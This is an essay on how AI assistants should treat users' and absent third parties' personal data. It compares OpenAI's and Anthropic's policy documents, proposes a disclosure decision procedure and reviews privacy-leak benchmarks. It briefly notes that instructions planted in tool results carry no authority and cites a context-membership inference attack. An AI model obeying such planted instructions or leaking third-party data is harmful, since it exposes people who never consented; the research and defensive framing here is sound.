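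The duty to control side effects has moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. That duty partly protected other people. In the 2025 text, side effects included sending emails and making web requests that contain sensitive user data, and the assistant was to avoid disrupting non-users as well as the user. The practical effect of the change may be small, because OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information when it explains what root-level rules are for. Mowshowitz also reports a new instruction that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task.

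The 2025 privacy rule, the alumni directory and the four checks come from the superseded text. A rule-writer can still borrow from them, but should compare them with the new wording before citing them as OpenAI's current policy.

The most relevant addition to OpenAI's Model Spec is a section on when a model should use what it has learned from earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tools. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it for IT professionals. Under this section, the model shouldn't use or mention a fact merely because it is available. It should weigh how helpful the fact is against the risk that the fact is out of date, misread by the model or seen by the wrong audience.

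OpenAI now explicitly requires contextual integrity. Information that suits a private reply may be out of place in an email, a Slack message or a document. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. OpenAI is therefore protecting data that the user disclosed about herself, because of who will read it.

Several other provisions that Cornelißen describes affect personal data:

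- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred. If a user has only asked about folic acid, a draft that mentions her pregnancy could be false as well as indiscreet.
- It should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- It should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive to get wrong. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.
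- It should never let a preference inferred from context override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
- It should answer fully and accurately when the user asks how it used context.

The last provision lets users find out why a fact appeared in a draft, provided the model's explanation is accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Examples that are too easy

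Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples don't show a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, because several reasons support the same answer and any one of them would be enough.

The pregnancy example has this problem because several reasons favor leaving the pregnancy out: it is sensitive, colleagues may not be the right audience, the user didn't ask the model to mention it, and the draft presumably works without it. A model that learned never to mention anybody's health would pass this example but fail a user who needed a letter about maternity leave. Changing one or two details at a time would show which reasons matter.

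| The user's request | What the assistant remembers | Should the draft mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell my colleagues that Tuesday's meeting has moved. | She is pregnant. | No. |
| Tell my colleagues my good news about the baby. | She is pregnant. | Yes. She has chosen to announce it. |
| Ask the personnel department how to apply for maternity leave. | She is pregnant. | Yes. The question makes little sense without it. |
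| Ask my colleagues to swap shifts so that I can look after my nephews. | Her sister is pregnant and unwell. | No. The childcare is reason enough. |
| Tell my colleagues what I'd like from the sandwich shop. | She is vegetarian. | Yes. Hardly anyone would mind. |
| Ask my manager to take me off the solvents bench this month. | She is pregnant. | Ask her. The manager may need the reason, but she may not have told anyone yet. |

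The solvents request is the most instructive because the task is a reason to disclose, but the audience is a reason not to. Published examples should include more requests like it.

The easy cases are still useful despite the criticism, because they set a minimum that testers can check without first settling an argument about norms. A model that fails them is clearly not ready to be given access to anyone's email. Mowshowitz also regards most of the line edits as improvements and considers the old Spec a solid document. OpenAI has previously written examples that draw finer distinctions. In the mayor example, the same user asks for the same person's office and mobile numbers, so only the privacy of the number varies. The remedy is to put harder variations beside the easy examples.

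### Anthropic's old principle and its new constitution

In 2023, Anthropic published a list of principles for training its Claude models, which it called a constitution. One principle required the model, when comparing two responses, to choose the one with the least personal, private or confidential information "belonging to others". The principle doesn't cover users' own data, so it comes close to the view that absent people need more protection.

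The principle would work badly as a complete rule. It doesn't account for who receives the information or why, so a reply that omits the brother's debts always ranks above one that includes them, even if Ana has asked how to help him pay them off. A blank reply would rank highest. But this principle was only one among many, and others could favor the opposite choice.

"Belonging" is also ambiguous. A phone number in the alumni directory belongs in one sense to the graduate and in another to the user who has the file. If it belongs to the graduate, the principle counts against the table that OpenAI's 2025 text required.

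Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and reserves firm rules for a few especially high-stakes matters. Privacy is one of many values that Claude should weigh. The constitution distinguishes the parties Claude acts for (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) from everyone else whose interests it should still consider. Claude would therefore act for Ana and give weight to her brother's and Daniel's interests without taking instructions from them.

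This describes an absent person's position better than the 2023 principle did. Claude can help Ana talk through the debts while noticing that her brother would hate to see them in a work email. But the constitution doesn't specify how to weigh his interest against her wish to explain herself, so two careful readers could reach different answers.

Mowshowitz draws a broader contrast, in which OpenAI's Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and the gap has, if anything, widened. But OpenAI's new material on context requires a good deal of judgement, so the two companies may be closer on personal data than their documents make them look.

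### Fixed rules, defaults and judgement

A fixed rule is one that nobody in the conversation can change. A stalker can't get around it with a moving story, and testers can easily check that the assistant follows it. It also binds developers. If the refusal to look up home addresses were only a default, a company could turn it off and build a people-finding service. But a fixed rule also blocks honest users with unusual reasons for asking, such as the man looking for his sister's old address.

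Fixed rules therefore suit the few cases where a mistake would do serious and lasting harm and where honest users usually have another way to get what they need. Finding a private individual's home address and sending a Social Security number to an unknown website are good candidates.

A rule may also be easier to change than it looks. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz noted that an earlier revision moved rules from outside the chain of command into it, so that whoever held the top level could change them. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's system messages could not override root-level rules, but OpenAI could still rewrite the document.

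Defaults suit the user's own data because the user is both the person they protect and the person who can change them. OpenAI's 2025 text had two kinds of default. Only an explicit instruction could override a user-level default, but a hint in the context could be enough to override a guideline. Requiring an explicit instruction seems right for health facts the assistant remembers, since a request to make an email "warmer and more personal" shouldn't lead it to mention the user's pregnancy. A hint is enough for it to mention that the user is vegetarian.

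Defaults work less well for absent people, because Ana would be lifting a restriction that protects her brother. If she explains that he told the whole family and half the office about his debts at Christmas, the assistant should take that seriously as evidence about the norm for sharing them. If she only says "mention the debts", the assistant still doesn't know whether he would accept that.

Judgement can handle cases that nobody wrote down, including most of those in the pregnancy table. But OpenAI argued in 2025 against relying on it alone, because working out every answer from general principles is impractical and makes a model's behaviour less predictable. Outsiders can also examine and object to a published rule more easily than a decision that a model makes afresh in each conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as part of an effort to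 build AI that more people can understand and help shape.

However, no privacy rule can remove judgement altogether. Even the fixed rule of 2025 depended on what was private in context. Rule writers can realistically choose only where the model uses judgement. With a short list of fixed prohibitions, changeable defaults for the user's own data and a set order of questions for everything else, the model would have to judge only fairly narrow points, such as whether a manager needs to know why someone wants a different bench.

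### An ordered decision procedure

The first step in the procedure below is to identify who would receive the data, because that alone settles many requests. The second is to identify whom the data is about, because that determines whose permission would count.

1. Who will receive the information? Include everyone whom the output or action reaches, such as a search engine, the owner of a website, another agent or the readers of a shared document. If only the user will see the result, the assistant should normally proceed. The main exception is a task that would find or work out something private about an absent person that the user doesn't already know.
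2. Whom does it concern? If it concerns only the user, her explicit instruction normally settles the matter. If it concerns an absent person, the assistant should consider whether this recipient would ordinarily learn such a thing from this user, and what the user has said about the person's wishes. Information about both of them needs both tests.
3. How did it arrive? The purpose and conditions are usually clearer for something typed beside the request than for a remembered fact or a tool result, and an inference may be wrong. If the tool result contains an instruction to send data somewhere, that instruction has no authority of its own.
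4. What does the task need? The assistant can imagine the draft without each personal detail in turn. If the draft still does its job, the detail isn't necessary.
5. Should the assistant proceed, trim, ask or decline? It should proceed if the recipient is appropriate and the details serve the task. It should trim if the task works without the doubtful details. It should ask if the user knows something that would change the answer. It should decline if the improper disclosure is the whole point of the request, and offer whatever legitimate help remains.

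The examples so far come out as follows.

| Information | Recipient | Concerns | How it arrived | Does the task need it? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's diabetes | Her team | Ana | Memory | No. The draft can propose a fixed lunch break without a reason. | Trim |
| The brother's debts | Her team | An absent person | Typed by Ana | No. "Family reasons" is enough. | Trim |
| Daniel's salary | Her team, including Daniel | An absent person | Tool result | No. | Trim |
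| Numbers in the alumni directory | The user | Absent people | Uploaded by the user | Yes. | Proceed |
| The mayor's mobile number | The user | An absent person | The assistant would have to find it | No. The office number works. | Decline, and give the office number |
| The pregnancy of the user at the solvents bench | Her manager | The user | Memory | Perhaps. | Ask |

When the assistant cuts details, it should usually say so briefly, such as "I've written 'family reasons' and left out the details". Ana can then restore them if her team already knows. If the assistant cut them silently, she might not notice, and it would have made a decision that was partly hers to make.

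An assistant should ask users questions sparingly. OpenAI warned in 2025 that requiring confirmation for trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically, which would make the important confirmations useless too. Its guidance on illicit requests also ruled out asking users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. "Does your manager know that you're pregnant?" is a good question because the user can answer it easily and the answer changes the draft. "Why do you want these phone numbers?" mostly prompts honest people to justify themselves and dishonest people to lie.

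Sometimes the user isn't there to answer because the assistant is working through tasks overnight. If the message can wait, the assistant should save a draft. If not, it should send the version with less personal information and tell the user what it left out. She can still give her manager the reason the next morning, but she couldn't take it back if the assistant had already sent it.

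## Handling what users disclose about themselves

Users seldom say what an assistant may do with a fact about them. They mention a diagnosis or a salary because it bears on their request. The assistant could use the fact in its answer, keep it for a later conversation, or send it to someone else. Consent covers only the purpose for which someone gave it, so a user who clearly wants the fact used in the answer has not, by doing so, agreed to let the assistant keep it or share it.

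### Answering the user

Someone who writes "I've just found out I have type 2 diabetes, what can I eat for breakfast?" wants the diagnosis to shape the answer. The assistant should simply use it to suggest suitable breakfasts. Such disclosures are common. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), and 47% said they discussed health or wellness with it. About 35% discussed their personal finances, and 27% sought support with their mental health.

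If a user mentions her diabetes when asking what to eat for breakfast, refusing to discuss it would protect nobody. Only she reads the reply, and she and the provider already have the information. But a refusal or a lecture on oversharing may teach her to leave out the diagnosis next time, and she could then get a breakfast suggestion that suits most people but is bad for her.

A privacy remark is worth making if it is short and the user can act on it. For example, if a user pastes in a whole clinic letter with her insurance number at the top, the assistant can answer her question and then add that it doesn't need the number, so she can leave it out next time.

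OpenAI's 2025 tax example gets this balance right. The assistant must avoid the doubtful website, but it still uses the user's income to tell her that she probably qualifies for the credit, an answer that a cruder privacy rule would have blocked.

An assistant should use what a user discloses about herself only where it's relevant to her request. If she mentions her diabetes when asking what to eat for breakfast, the assistant shouldn't estimate her life expectancy, or bring up the diabetes when she later asks about her tenancy agreement. It should ask for more personal information only when the answer depends on it. It might ask whether she takes insulin, since that may change the advice, but it needn't ask whether she is comfortable sharing her condition.

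### Remembering for later

An assistant may store what a user discloses long after answering the question that prompted it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, who requested copies of their data under the GDPR and donated them to research. Of the 2,050 saved memories, only 4% followed a message containing a request such as "remember" or "note that", and ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked. A search for set phrases will miss some requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that ChatGPT saved most memories unasked.

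According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI stated in its documentation that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Yet 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories. One entry recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Someone could easily mention that in passing without expecting a permanent record of it. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model sorted the memories into legal categories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The conversations also predate the rules on memory that OpenAI published in October 2026.

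An assistant should be able to save health facts, because a user with a nut allergy doesn't want to repeat it before every recipe, and an assistant that forgets it could hurt her. For ordinary preferences, saving the fact and showing the user that it is saved is probably enough. For health, debts, legal trouble and the like, the assistant should ask once and name the purpose: "Shall I remember your diabetes for future meal plans?" A yes to that question is reasonably specific consent. The assistant should store the purpose and date with the fact, so that it can later check what the user agreed to and whether the fact might be out of date.

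The note should also show whether the user stated the fact or the model inferred it. Dash and colleagues used a model to rate how well each memory followed from the user's own history. It rated 77% as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said and 14% as logical inferences. It rated another 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that the rating model wasn't given.

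In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." A mistake there would be harmless, but the same kind of inference could turn "What are the early signs of diabetic nerve damage?" into "User has diabetes", when the person asking might be a nurse, a worried son or a novelist. If the guess appears in a reply, it does little harm because the user can correct it immediately. Once the model stores it, it looks like any other fact. A sensible rule would let the model use a sensitive guess only tentatively and within the current answer, and require it to check with the user before saving the guess or telling anyone else.

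Using a memory about the user can make a reply worse, even when the memory is accurate and only the user reads the reply. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites results from PersistBench, a test of models with long-term memory. The median failure rate was 53% for bringing a memory from one part of the user's life into an unrelated one, and above 90% for deferring to the user's remembered beliefs when the question called for a neutral answer. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat permission to remember something as permission to mention it.

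### When a company shares the chats

What users disclose about themselves can reach outsiders in two ways. The provider can hand over the conversations, or the assistant can include a fact in a form, letter or search that the user asked for. The survey by Tran and colleagues is about the first.

About 82% of Tran and colleagues' respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, ranking them above the contents of emails and social media posts but below text messages, phone calls and health status. Before giving those ratings, each respondent judged 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios randomly varied seven details, including the recipient (a hospital, an insurer, a big technology company), the purpose, the topic of the chats and whether anyone had asked for consent.

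The scenarios averaged 37.6 for appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 100, and consent raised scores only slightly. In the reference scenario, a hospital in the United States received anonymised chats, stripped of identifying details, after someone had asked the user for consent. Its estimated score was only about 41. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the score by roughly 4 points, leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2, and skipping anonymisation lowered it by a little over 1. Telling users without asking them scored about the same as asking. On average, respondents didn't really accept any of these ways of sharing chats, with or without consent. The wording may have weakened the effect of consent, because the scenarios specified only that someone had asked for it, not that the user had given it.

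The recipient, purpose and topic made no detectable difference to respondents' answers about sharing chat logs. This may not count against contextual integrity, which predicts different answers for a hospital and an advertiser, because every scenario involved a secondary use, such as training models, predicting behaviour or fighting terrorism, and the user never wanted the recipient to have the data. Random combinations also produced odd cases, such as a hospital that wanted the chats for personalised advertising. The survey supports a firm default against sharing chat logs for other people's purposes, but it provides very little evidence about whether an assistant should include a user's diabetes on a form for her doctor.

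Respondents were also reluctant to connect other accounts. When asked whether they would give a chatbot access in return for more personal answers, they averaged 63 out of 100 for their chat history but 17 for their email. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised the email figure to 25. This suggests that people who tell an assistant a lot about themselves may still object to it looking for more information.

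### Filling in forms

When the user does want something sent, the assistant may share whatever personal data the task needs. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, tested whether models could work out which data a task needs. They wrote 126 forms for 14 situations, such as opening a bank account or subscribing to a clothes shop's newsletter, and gave the assistant 51 types of personal data about invented people. Eight human raters judged which types each situation required. A type counted as necessary only if no rater disagreed, except where a law already settled the matter.

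The researchers compared four designs, all built by prompting existing models:

- A self-censoring assistant fills in the form and leaves out whatever seems inappropriate.
- A yes-or-no supervisor first decides whether to fill each field, and a separate filler sees only the approved fields.
- A reasoning supervisor explains its view before deciding.
- A contextual-integrity supervisor writes out the parameters of the information flow, then decides.

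Leakage is the share of fields the assistant should have left blank but filled. Utility is the share of fields it should have filled and filled correctly. With Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time, the designs scored as follows.

| Design | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censoring | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Yes-or-no supervisor | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning supervisor | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Contextual-integrity supervisor | 0.01 | 0.86 |

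Most of the gain came from separating the decision to share information from the writing. Naming the parameters of the information flow added a few points of utility with Gemini Ultra and made a bigger difference with Mistral Small, a weaker model. Mistral Small's leakage was 0.77 for the self-censoring assistant, 0.38 for the yes-or-no supervisor and 0.06 for the supervisor based on contextual integrity. With Gemini Pro, however, the contextual-integrity supervisor leaked slightly more than the yes-or-no one (0.04 against 0.01), but it also filled in more of what the form needed.

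The supervisors could also choose to ask the user, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues counted this as correct when the human judgements were unclear, as they were for about a quarter of the combinations of data type and situation. Likewise, when sensible people disagree about whether the recipient needs the information, an assistant should ask the user to decide.

These models are now outdated, and the test was easy because each form had labelled fields, the assistant handled them one at a time, and nobody tried to trick it. Writing letters is harder because the model has to choose what to mention.

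### Writing letters from a full memory

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how models use what they remember about a user. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 attributes each, covering nine areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. A model received all of a person's attributes as memories and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, including applying for a loan and negotiating with a landlord. The same fact could be essential in one message and out of place in another, just as blood pressure belongs in a letter to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser.

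There were too many combinations to label by hand, so GPT-5 labeled them while playing three characters with strong, moderate and weak concern for privacy. Attributes counted toward the score only if all three characters agreed on the label, and the rest were excluded as ambiguous. The average task had about 7 attributes to share and 84 to withhold.

The benchmark measures completeness and violations. Completeness is the average share of needed attributes that appear in a message. An attribute counts as violated if the model reveals it even once in five attempts at any task where it is out of place.

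| Model | Attributes violated | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least information but also shared the least of what the tasks required, which suggests a trade-off. The trade-off is loose, because GPT-5 shared almost as much of the required information as Qwen-3 32B with little more than a third as many violations. GPT-5 may have had some advantage because it also supplied the labels.

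Violations built up with use. For GPT-5, the share of attributes violated was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, with a single attempt at each. Five attempts at each task brought it to 25.1%, because the model revealed different facts in response to the same prompt. If a model has a probability $p$ of revealing a fact in one attempt, the probability that it does so at least once in $n$ attempts is

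$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

A 5% risk therefore becomes about 23% over five attempts. A measure that counts every slip is bound to rise with more attempts, so the size of the increase is what matters. The 9.6% figure is probably closer to everyday experience, because a user who generates five drafts normally sends only one. But someone who relies on an assistant for years will send far more than 40 messages.

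GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B leaked some startling details. A landlord learned that the tenant's nursing licence was suspended, and a benefits coordinator received the case number of a divorce. GPT-5 came closer to sharing the right information with a financial aid office, giving it 82% of the financial details it needed but also 14% of those it didn't. Models could often identify the relevant area of a person's life but chose poorly which details from it to share.

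Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried privacy prompts on GPT-5. The strictest prompt, which told the model to limit itself to the absolute minimum of information and put privacy above all else, reduced both violations and completeness because the model said less. A prompt that stressed getting the task done increased both. Letting a model reason before answering worked better. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen-3 30B, the reasoning version committed fewer violations with almost no loss of completeness.

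Adding more out-of-place facts to GPT-5's memory increased its violations without making its messages any more complete. An assistant might therefore lose little if it selected the relevant memories first and showed only those to the model that writes the message. The supervisor that hides fields from the form-filler works in much the same way.

The benchmark is limited to invented people and single exchanges. Its judging model counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full, which probably makes both leakage and completeness look lower than they are. The models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe today's assistants.

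### Leaks that no message states

Later researchers have also studied what agents reveal through their actions. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that shop on Amazon and eBay. In their running example, a user wants affordable glucose test strips, and her messages show that she has type 2 diabetes and is divorced. Buying the strips more or less requires revealing the diabetes, but not the divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product for divorce parties.

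Agents disclosed users' information more often by clicking than by typing. With GPT-4o and one of the two agent systems, Roh and colleagues counted 905 explicit disclosures through actions on Amazon and 182 through text. The total includes trivia such as a preference for Bluetooth, so it overstates the harm. Removing irrelevant details before the agent started raised its success rate in most settings, by up to 17.9 percentage points. Telling the agent to avoid irrelevant information seemed to increase the rate of oversharing, from 59% to 86%, although that test covered only 13 invented users.

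A message can also hint at a fact that it never mentions. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that infers, better than chance, whether a particular memory was in the model's context, even when the text doesn't discuss it. *InferPriv* (2026) studies the same problem in everyday messages from personalised assistants. Preferences can also leak into messages where they don't belong, as when an assistant puts jokes in a letter to the tax office because the user likes them. *BenchPreS* measures mistakes of this kind, and the models that followed users' preferences most faithfully were also more likely to misapply them.

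Withholding a fact from the model that writes a message prevents hints about it, at least in that message, whereas instructing the model not to mention the fact does not.

### Ana's diabetes in three tasks

Ana told her assistant about her diabetes while asking for a meal plan, and the assistant saved a note about it. Under the decision procedure, the assistant treats this fact differently in each of the following tasks.

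Suppose Ana told an assistant about her diabetes when planning meals, and now asks what to cook this week. The assistant should take her diabetes into account because the menu depends on it, the information concerns only her, only she will see the answer, and she shared it for the same purpose. It can add "I've kept your diabetes in mind" so that she can correct the information if it's out of date. If she asks for a birthday cake for a friend's party, the assistant shouldn't assume that the cake must suit her. It could ask whether she'll be eating it.

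Later Ana is ill for three days and asks the assistant to complete a sick-leave form for her employer. The form needs her name and the dates, and has a box for the reason. The assistant knows that Ana has diabetes and that she has been ill, but she hasn't said that one caused the other. She may have had flu. Writing "diabetes" in the box would present a guess to her employer as fact. Even if the guess is right, workplaces differ in how much detail they expect. The assistant should fill in the rest and ask: "What would you like to give as the reason? 'Illness' may be enough." It shouldn't offer "diabetes" as the default answer, because people in a hurry accept defaults.

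Finally, in Ana's email to her team about the planning day, the assistant should propose a fixed lunch break and leave out the reason. Plenty of people like a fixed lunch, so asking for one reveals little. Asking that nobody bring sugary snacks would reveal more, so the assistant should leave that out too unless Ana wants it.

She might, however, reply, "Tell them I'm diabetic, or they'll let the morning session run over." The information is hers, she has chosen the audience, and she has a good reason, so the assistant should write the sentence without a warning. Her instruction covers only this email, so the assistant should leave out the diabetes when she next writes to the same team about the budget.

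## Handling what users say or ask about absent people

Ana can authorise her assistant to tell the team about her diabetes, but not about her brother's debts. Yet she may need far more help with the debts. An assistant that avoided discussing them would fail her, and one that treated them like any other fact might disclose them to others. The right response depends mostly on what she asks it to do.

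### How often users bring other people in

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure what people reveal to chatbots. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. They used GPT-4 to sort the sample by task and a commercial detector to find names, addresses and other identifying details. The detector flagged something in over 70% of queries. It did so in 48% of translation queries and 16% of code-editing queries, two tasks where the researchers had not expected much personal data.

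These figures don't show how often users disclosed data about somebody else. The nearest category, quoted emails and messages, was excluded because GPT-4's labels for it were correct less than 70% of the time. The detector also flagged the names of fictional characters, and many WildChat users asked for stories.

The examples are more informative about absent people. One user pasted in notes for a recommendation letter, including a student's marks. Another supplied a business email naming a man and the price he had agreed to. A third asked whether it was wrong to stop texting a girlfriend who had posted a video with another boy. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that users who asked for help writing to someone often copied in private emails and text messages word for word, especially when writing about work and money.

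A later study, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), does count some data about other people. It used the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users, up to January 2026. GPT-4o labelled the conversations and found personal data in 35% of them, and in more than half of conversations about drafting emails. Information about family and friends appeared in 12.8% of turns (a turn is one message and its reply), but it is unclear whether this is a share of all turns or only of the 22% that contained any personal data. If the latter, it is about 3% of all turns, which is still roughly 70 messages per participant. The labels matched human judgements 79% of the time, so these numbers are approximate. They also leave out colleagues, landlords and clients.

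An assistant that hesitated whenever a user mentioned a relative would hesitate often. Researchers have paid little attention to how assistants handle mentions of absent people. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and recorded 123 roles played by people other than the user. Only 8 of those roles involved someone who merely appeared in the user's data. Most of the research concerns people who share an assistant or receive messages from one.

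### From advice to tracking someone down

The following requests all concern a flatmate who isn't in the conversation.

| Type of request | Example | What could change for the flatmate | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | My flatmate drinks every night. How do I bring it up? | Very little. Only the user reads the reply. | Help fully |
| Summary | Summarise this long message from my flatmate. | Very little, unless the user passes it on. | Help fully |
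| Draft | Tell our landlord why my flatmate's rent is late. | The landlord learns something about him. | Help, but trim |
| Memory | Remember what I've told you about my flatmate. | A record outlasts the conversation. | Save only what the user will need |
| Inference | Going by his messages, is my flatmate gay? | The user learns, or wrongly believes, something he chose not to say. | Decline to guess, and help the user talk to him |
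| Search | My old flatmate has cut me off. Where does he live now? | The user can turn up at his door. | Decline |

Advice and summaries give nobody new facts about the flatmate. A drafted message gives such facts to someone else, while an inference or a search gives them to the user. Memory, inference and search can also combine harmless details into something revealing. The flatmate's likely objection matters too, but it can't decide the question alone, since he might also object to the user getting advice about his drinking.

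When a user asks for advice about someone else, the assistant should use every relevant detail. For example, how a user should raise a flatmate's drinking with him depends on whether he has tried to stop, whether he gets angry and whether he has just lost his job. The assistant should be more careful about adding its own labels. If it replies that the flatmate "sounds like an alcoholic", it turns one person's complaint into something close to a diagnosis, which the user may repeat to him or to others.

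As with the alumni directory, a user who asks for a summary already has the material. If a colleague writes in an email that a project is late because she is having chemotherapy, a summary for the user should include the reason, but one for the whole department probably shouldn't. The assistant should also keep to what people wrote. If someone writes "Priya may need some time off", the summary shouldn't describe Priya as ill.

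### How much to trim from a draft

A draft can usually tell the recipient something without telling them everything. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, took 60 scenarios in which sharing would normally break a privacy norm and produced nine versions of each message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, somebody messages a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, a survivor of partner violence. The mildest version reads, "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The fullest gives Emily's name, the park where she jogs each morning and the name of the place where she attended a meeting.

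The 169 American participants judged these messages from the perspective of the sender, the recipient or the person described. Some imagined a human sender and others an AI agent acting for the sender. People accepted fewer of the detailed and identifiable versions, and they were less tolerant of identifying details when an AI agent sent the message. One participant imagined a friend's agent sharing the participant's recent trauma, and accepted the general versions but rejected the detailed ones.

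This supports starting with a general version when the user hasn't said how much to include. The evidence is limited because Guo and colleagues highlighted the details and identifiers in each message, which probably made participants notice them more than they would in everyday life. Removing a name does little if the recipient can easily guess who the message is about. In Emily's case, the park matters more than her name, because the mutual friend already knows her and a violent former partner could use the location to find her.

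Removing details about an absent person can also do harm. If the user is writing to Emily's doctor at her request, the doctor may need the exact symptoms and dates. The assistant should remove only what the recipient doesn't need, and sometimes it shouldn't remove anything.

### Remembering absent people

Users can put other people's data into an assistant's memory without meaning to. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of memory in commercial assistants, describes pasted documents and copied emails as one way this happens. The user may only want a reply drafted and not expect the assistant to keep anything. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked, but they did not count how many were about other people.

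By default, an assistant should save nothing about absent people from pasted material. It can save facts that the user will clearly need again, such as a daughter's nut allergy. For delicate matters, it can often record the user's need without the other person's secret. A note that the user "wants help staying calm in arguments at home" is nearly as useful as one about a flatmate's drinking, and it would harm the flatmate much less if the wrong person saw it.

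Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants keep each piece of information tied to the person it concerns, even after summarising or storing it. This would help an assistant avoid attributing the brother's debt to Ana. They also note that such labels can mean storing more data about identifiable people. An assistant that kept an entry for everyone in the user's life would have a small file on each of them. Labels therefore make sense for facts the assistant has good reason to keep, but they don't justify keeping more.

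### Guessing and searching

The fact that a user already has the material does not justify an assistant drawing new conclusions from it. Chen and colleagues describe research in which agents combined details scattered across messages, emails, calendars and documents to infer sensitive information about people the user knew. The user may have had every message for years without realising what could be inferred from them together.

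A wrong guess about someone can be worse than a right one. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec listed inaccurate, potentially damaging information about a person as an example of a mistake that social media could amplify. If friends wrongly believe that a flatmate is gay, pregnant or in the country illegally, the flatmate may have no easy way to correct them.

Many inferences are harmless, though, such as whether a message sounds annoyed, and some are urgent. If a user says that his mother's face is drooping and her speech is slurred, the assistant should immediately say that this could be a stroke and tell him to call an ambulance. She would almost certainly want him to know. The assistant should decline to guess at something the person has apparently kept private if the user has no pressing need to know it. It can still help the user become someone the flatmate would feel able to confide in.

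Searches need a similar distinction. Looking up the professional background of someone the user will interview is normal preparation. But collecting a former flatmate's address, gym times and photos of his car would help the user follow him, even if each item is public. If the flatmate owes the user money, the assistant can explain how to make a formal claim, which doesn't require tracking his movements.

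### What each side could say

A major reason for an assistant to help is that users often need to describe people who have power over them and have treated them badly, such as a manager who withholds wages, a landlord who lets himself in, or a husband who controls the money. A rule against discussing people who haven't consented would protect these people most, since none of them would agree to be discussed. Helping can also benefit the absent person directly, as when someone asks what to say to a friend who has had a miscarriage.

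The absent person could object that the assistant hears only one side. If a user complains about a flatmate who has been paying most of the bills, a mutual friend would know about the bills and might say so. The assistant doesn't know, and the flatmate can't correct it because he doesn't know the conversation is happening. An assistant is also more capable than most confidants. It can read four years of messages and draw up a timeline, which a friend listening to a complaint wouldn't usually do.

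I think both arguments are right, but about different requests. When a user asks for advice about someone else, the assistant can treat that person fairly by saying that it has heard only the user's version and suggesting other explanations, while still giving useful advice. Such fairness doesn't protect someone whose address the assistant gives out, because the answer itself does the harm. So an assistant should help generously with advice, but search for private individuals only with a good reason.

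### Parents and carers

Parents have to discuss their children, and they usually make the decisions for young ones. If a mother says that her seven-year-old has started wetting the bed, the assistant should help without commenting on privacy. The case is harder when a father says that his sixteen-year-old daughter has left her phone unlocked and asks for a summary of her messages to her boyfriend, because a girl of that age can reasonably expect some privacy from her parents. Chen and colleagues describe how parents who shared an AI account with their children inspected the histories, screened prompts or required permission, which left the children with less control over their conversations.

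When a father asks an assistant to go through his daughter's messages, the assistant should ask what has worried him. If he pastes in a message in which an adult stranger asks her to meet in secret, it should explain the danger and tell him how to respond. If he only wants to know what she is doing, it should decline to go through her messages and help him talk to her instead. A rule based on age alone would treat both cases the same way and so get one of them wrong.

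Carers usually need full detail. Suppose a woman lists her father's medicines and asks whether one of them could be making him dizzy. If the assistant left his prostate drug out of its answer to spare his dignity, it could hide the cause. But if she then asks for an update to send to the whole family, the assistant should mention the dizziness only if they need to know, and leave out his prostate condition unless he has told them about it.

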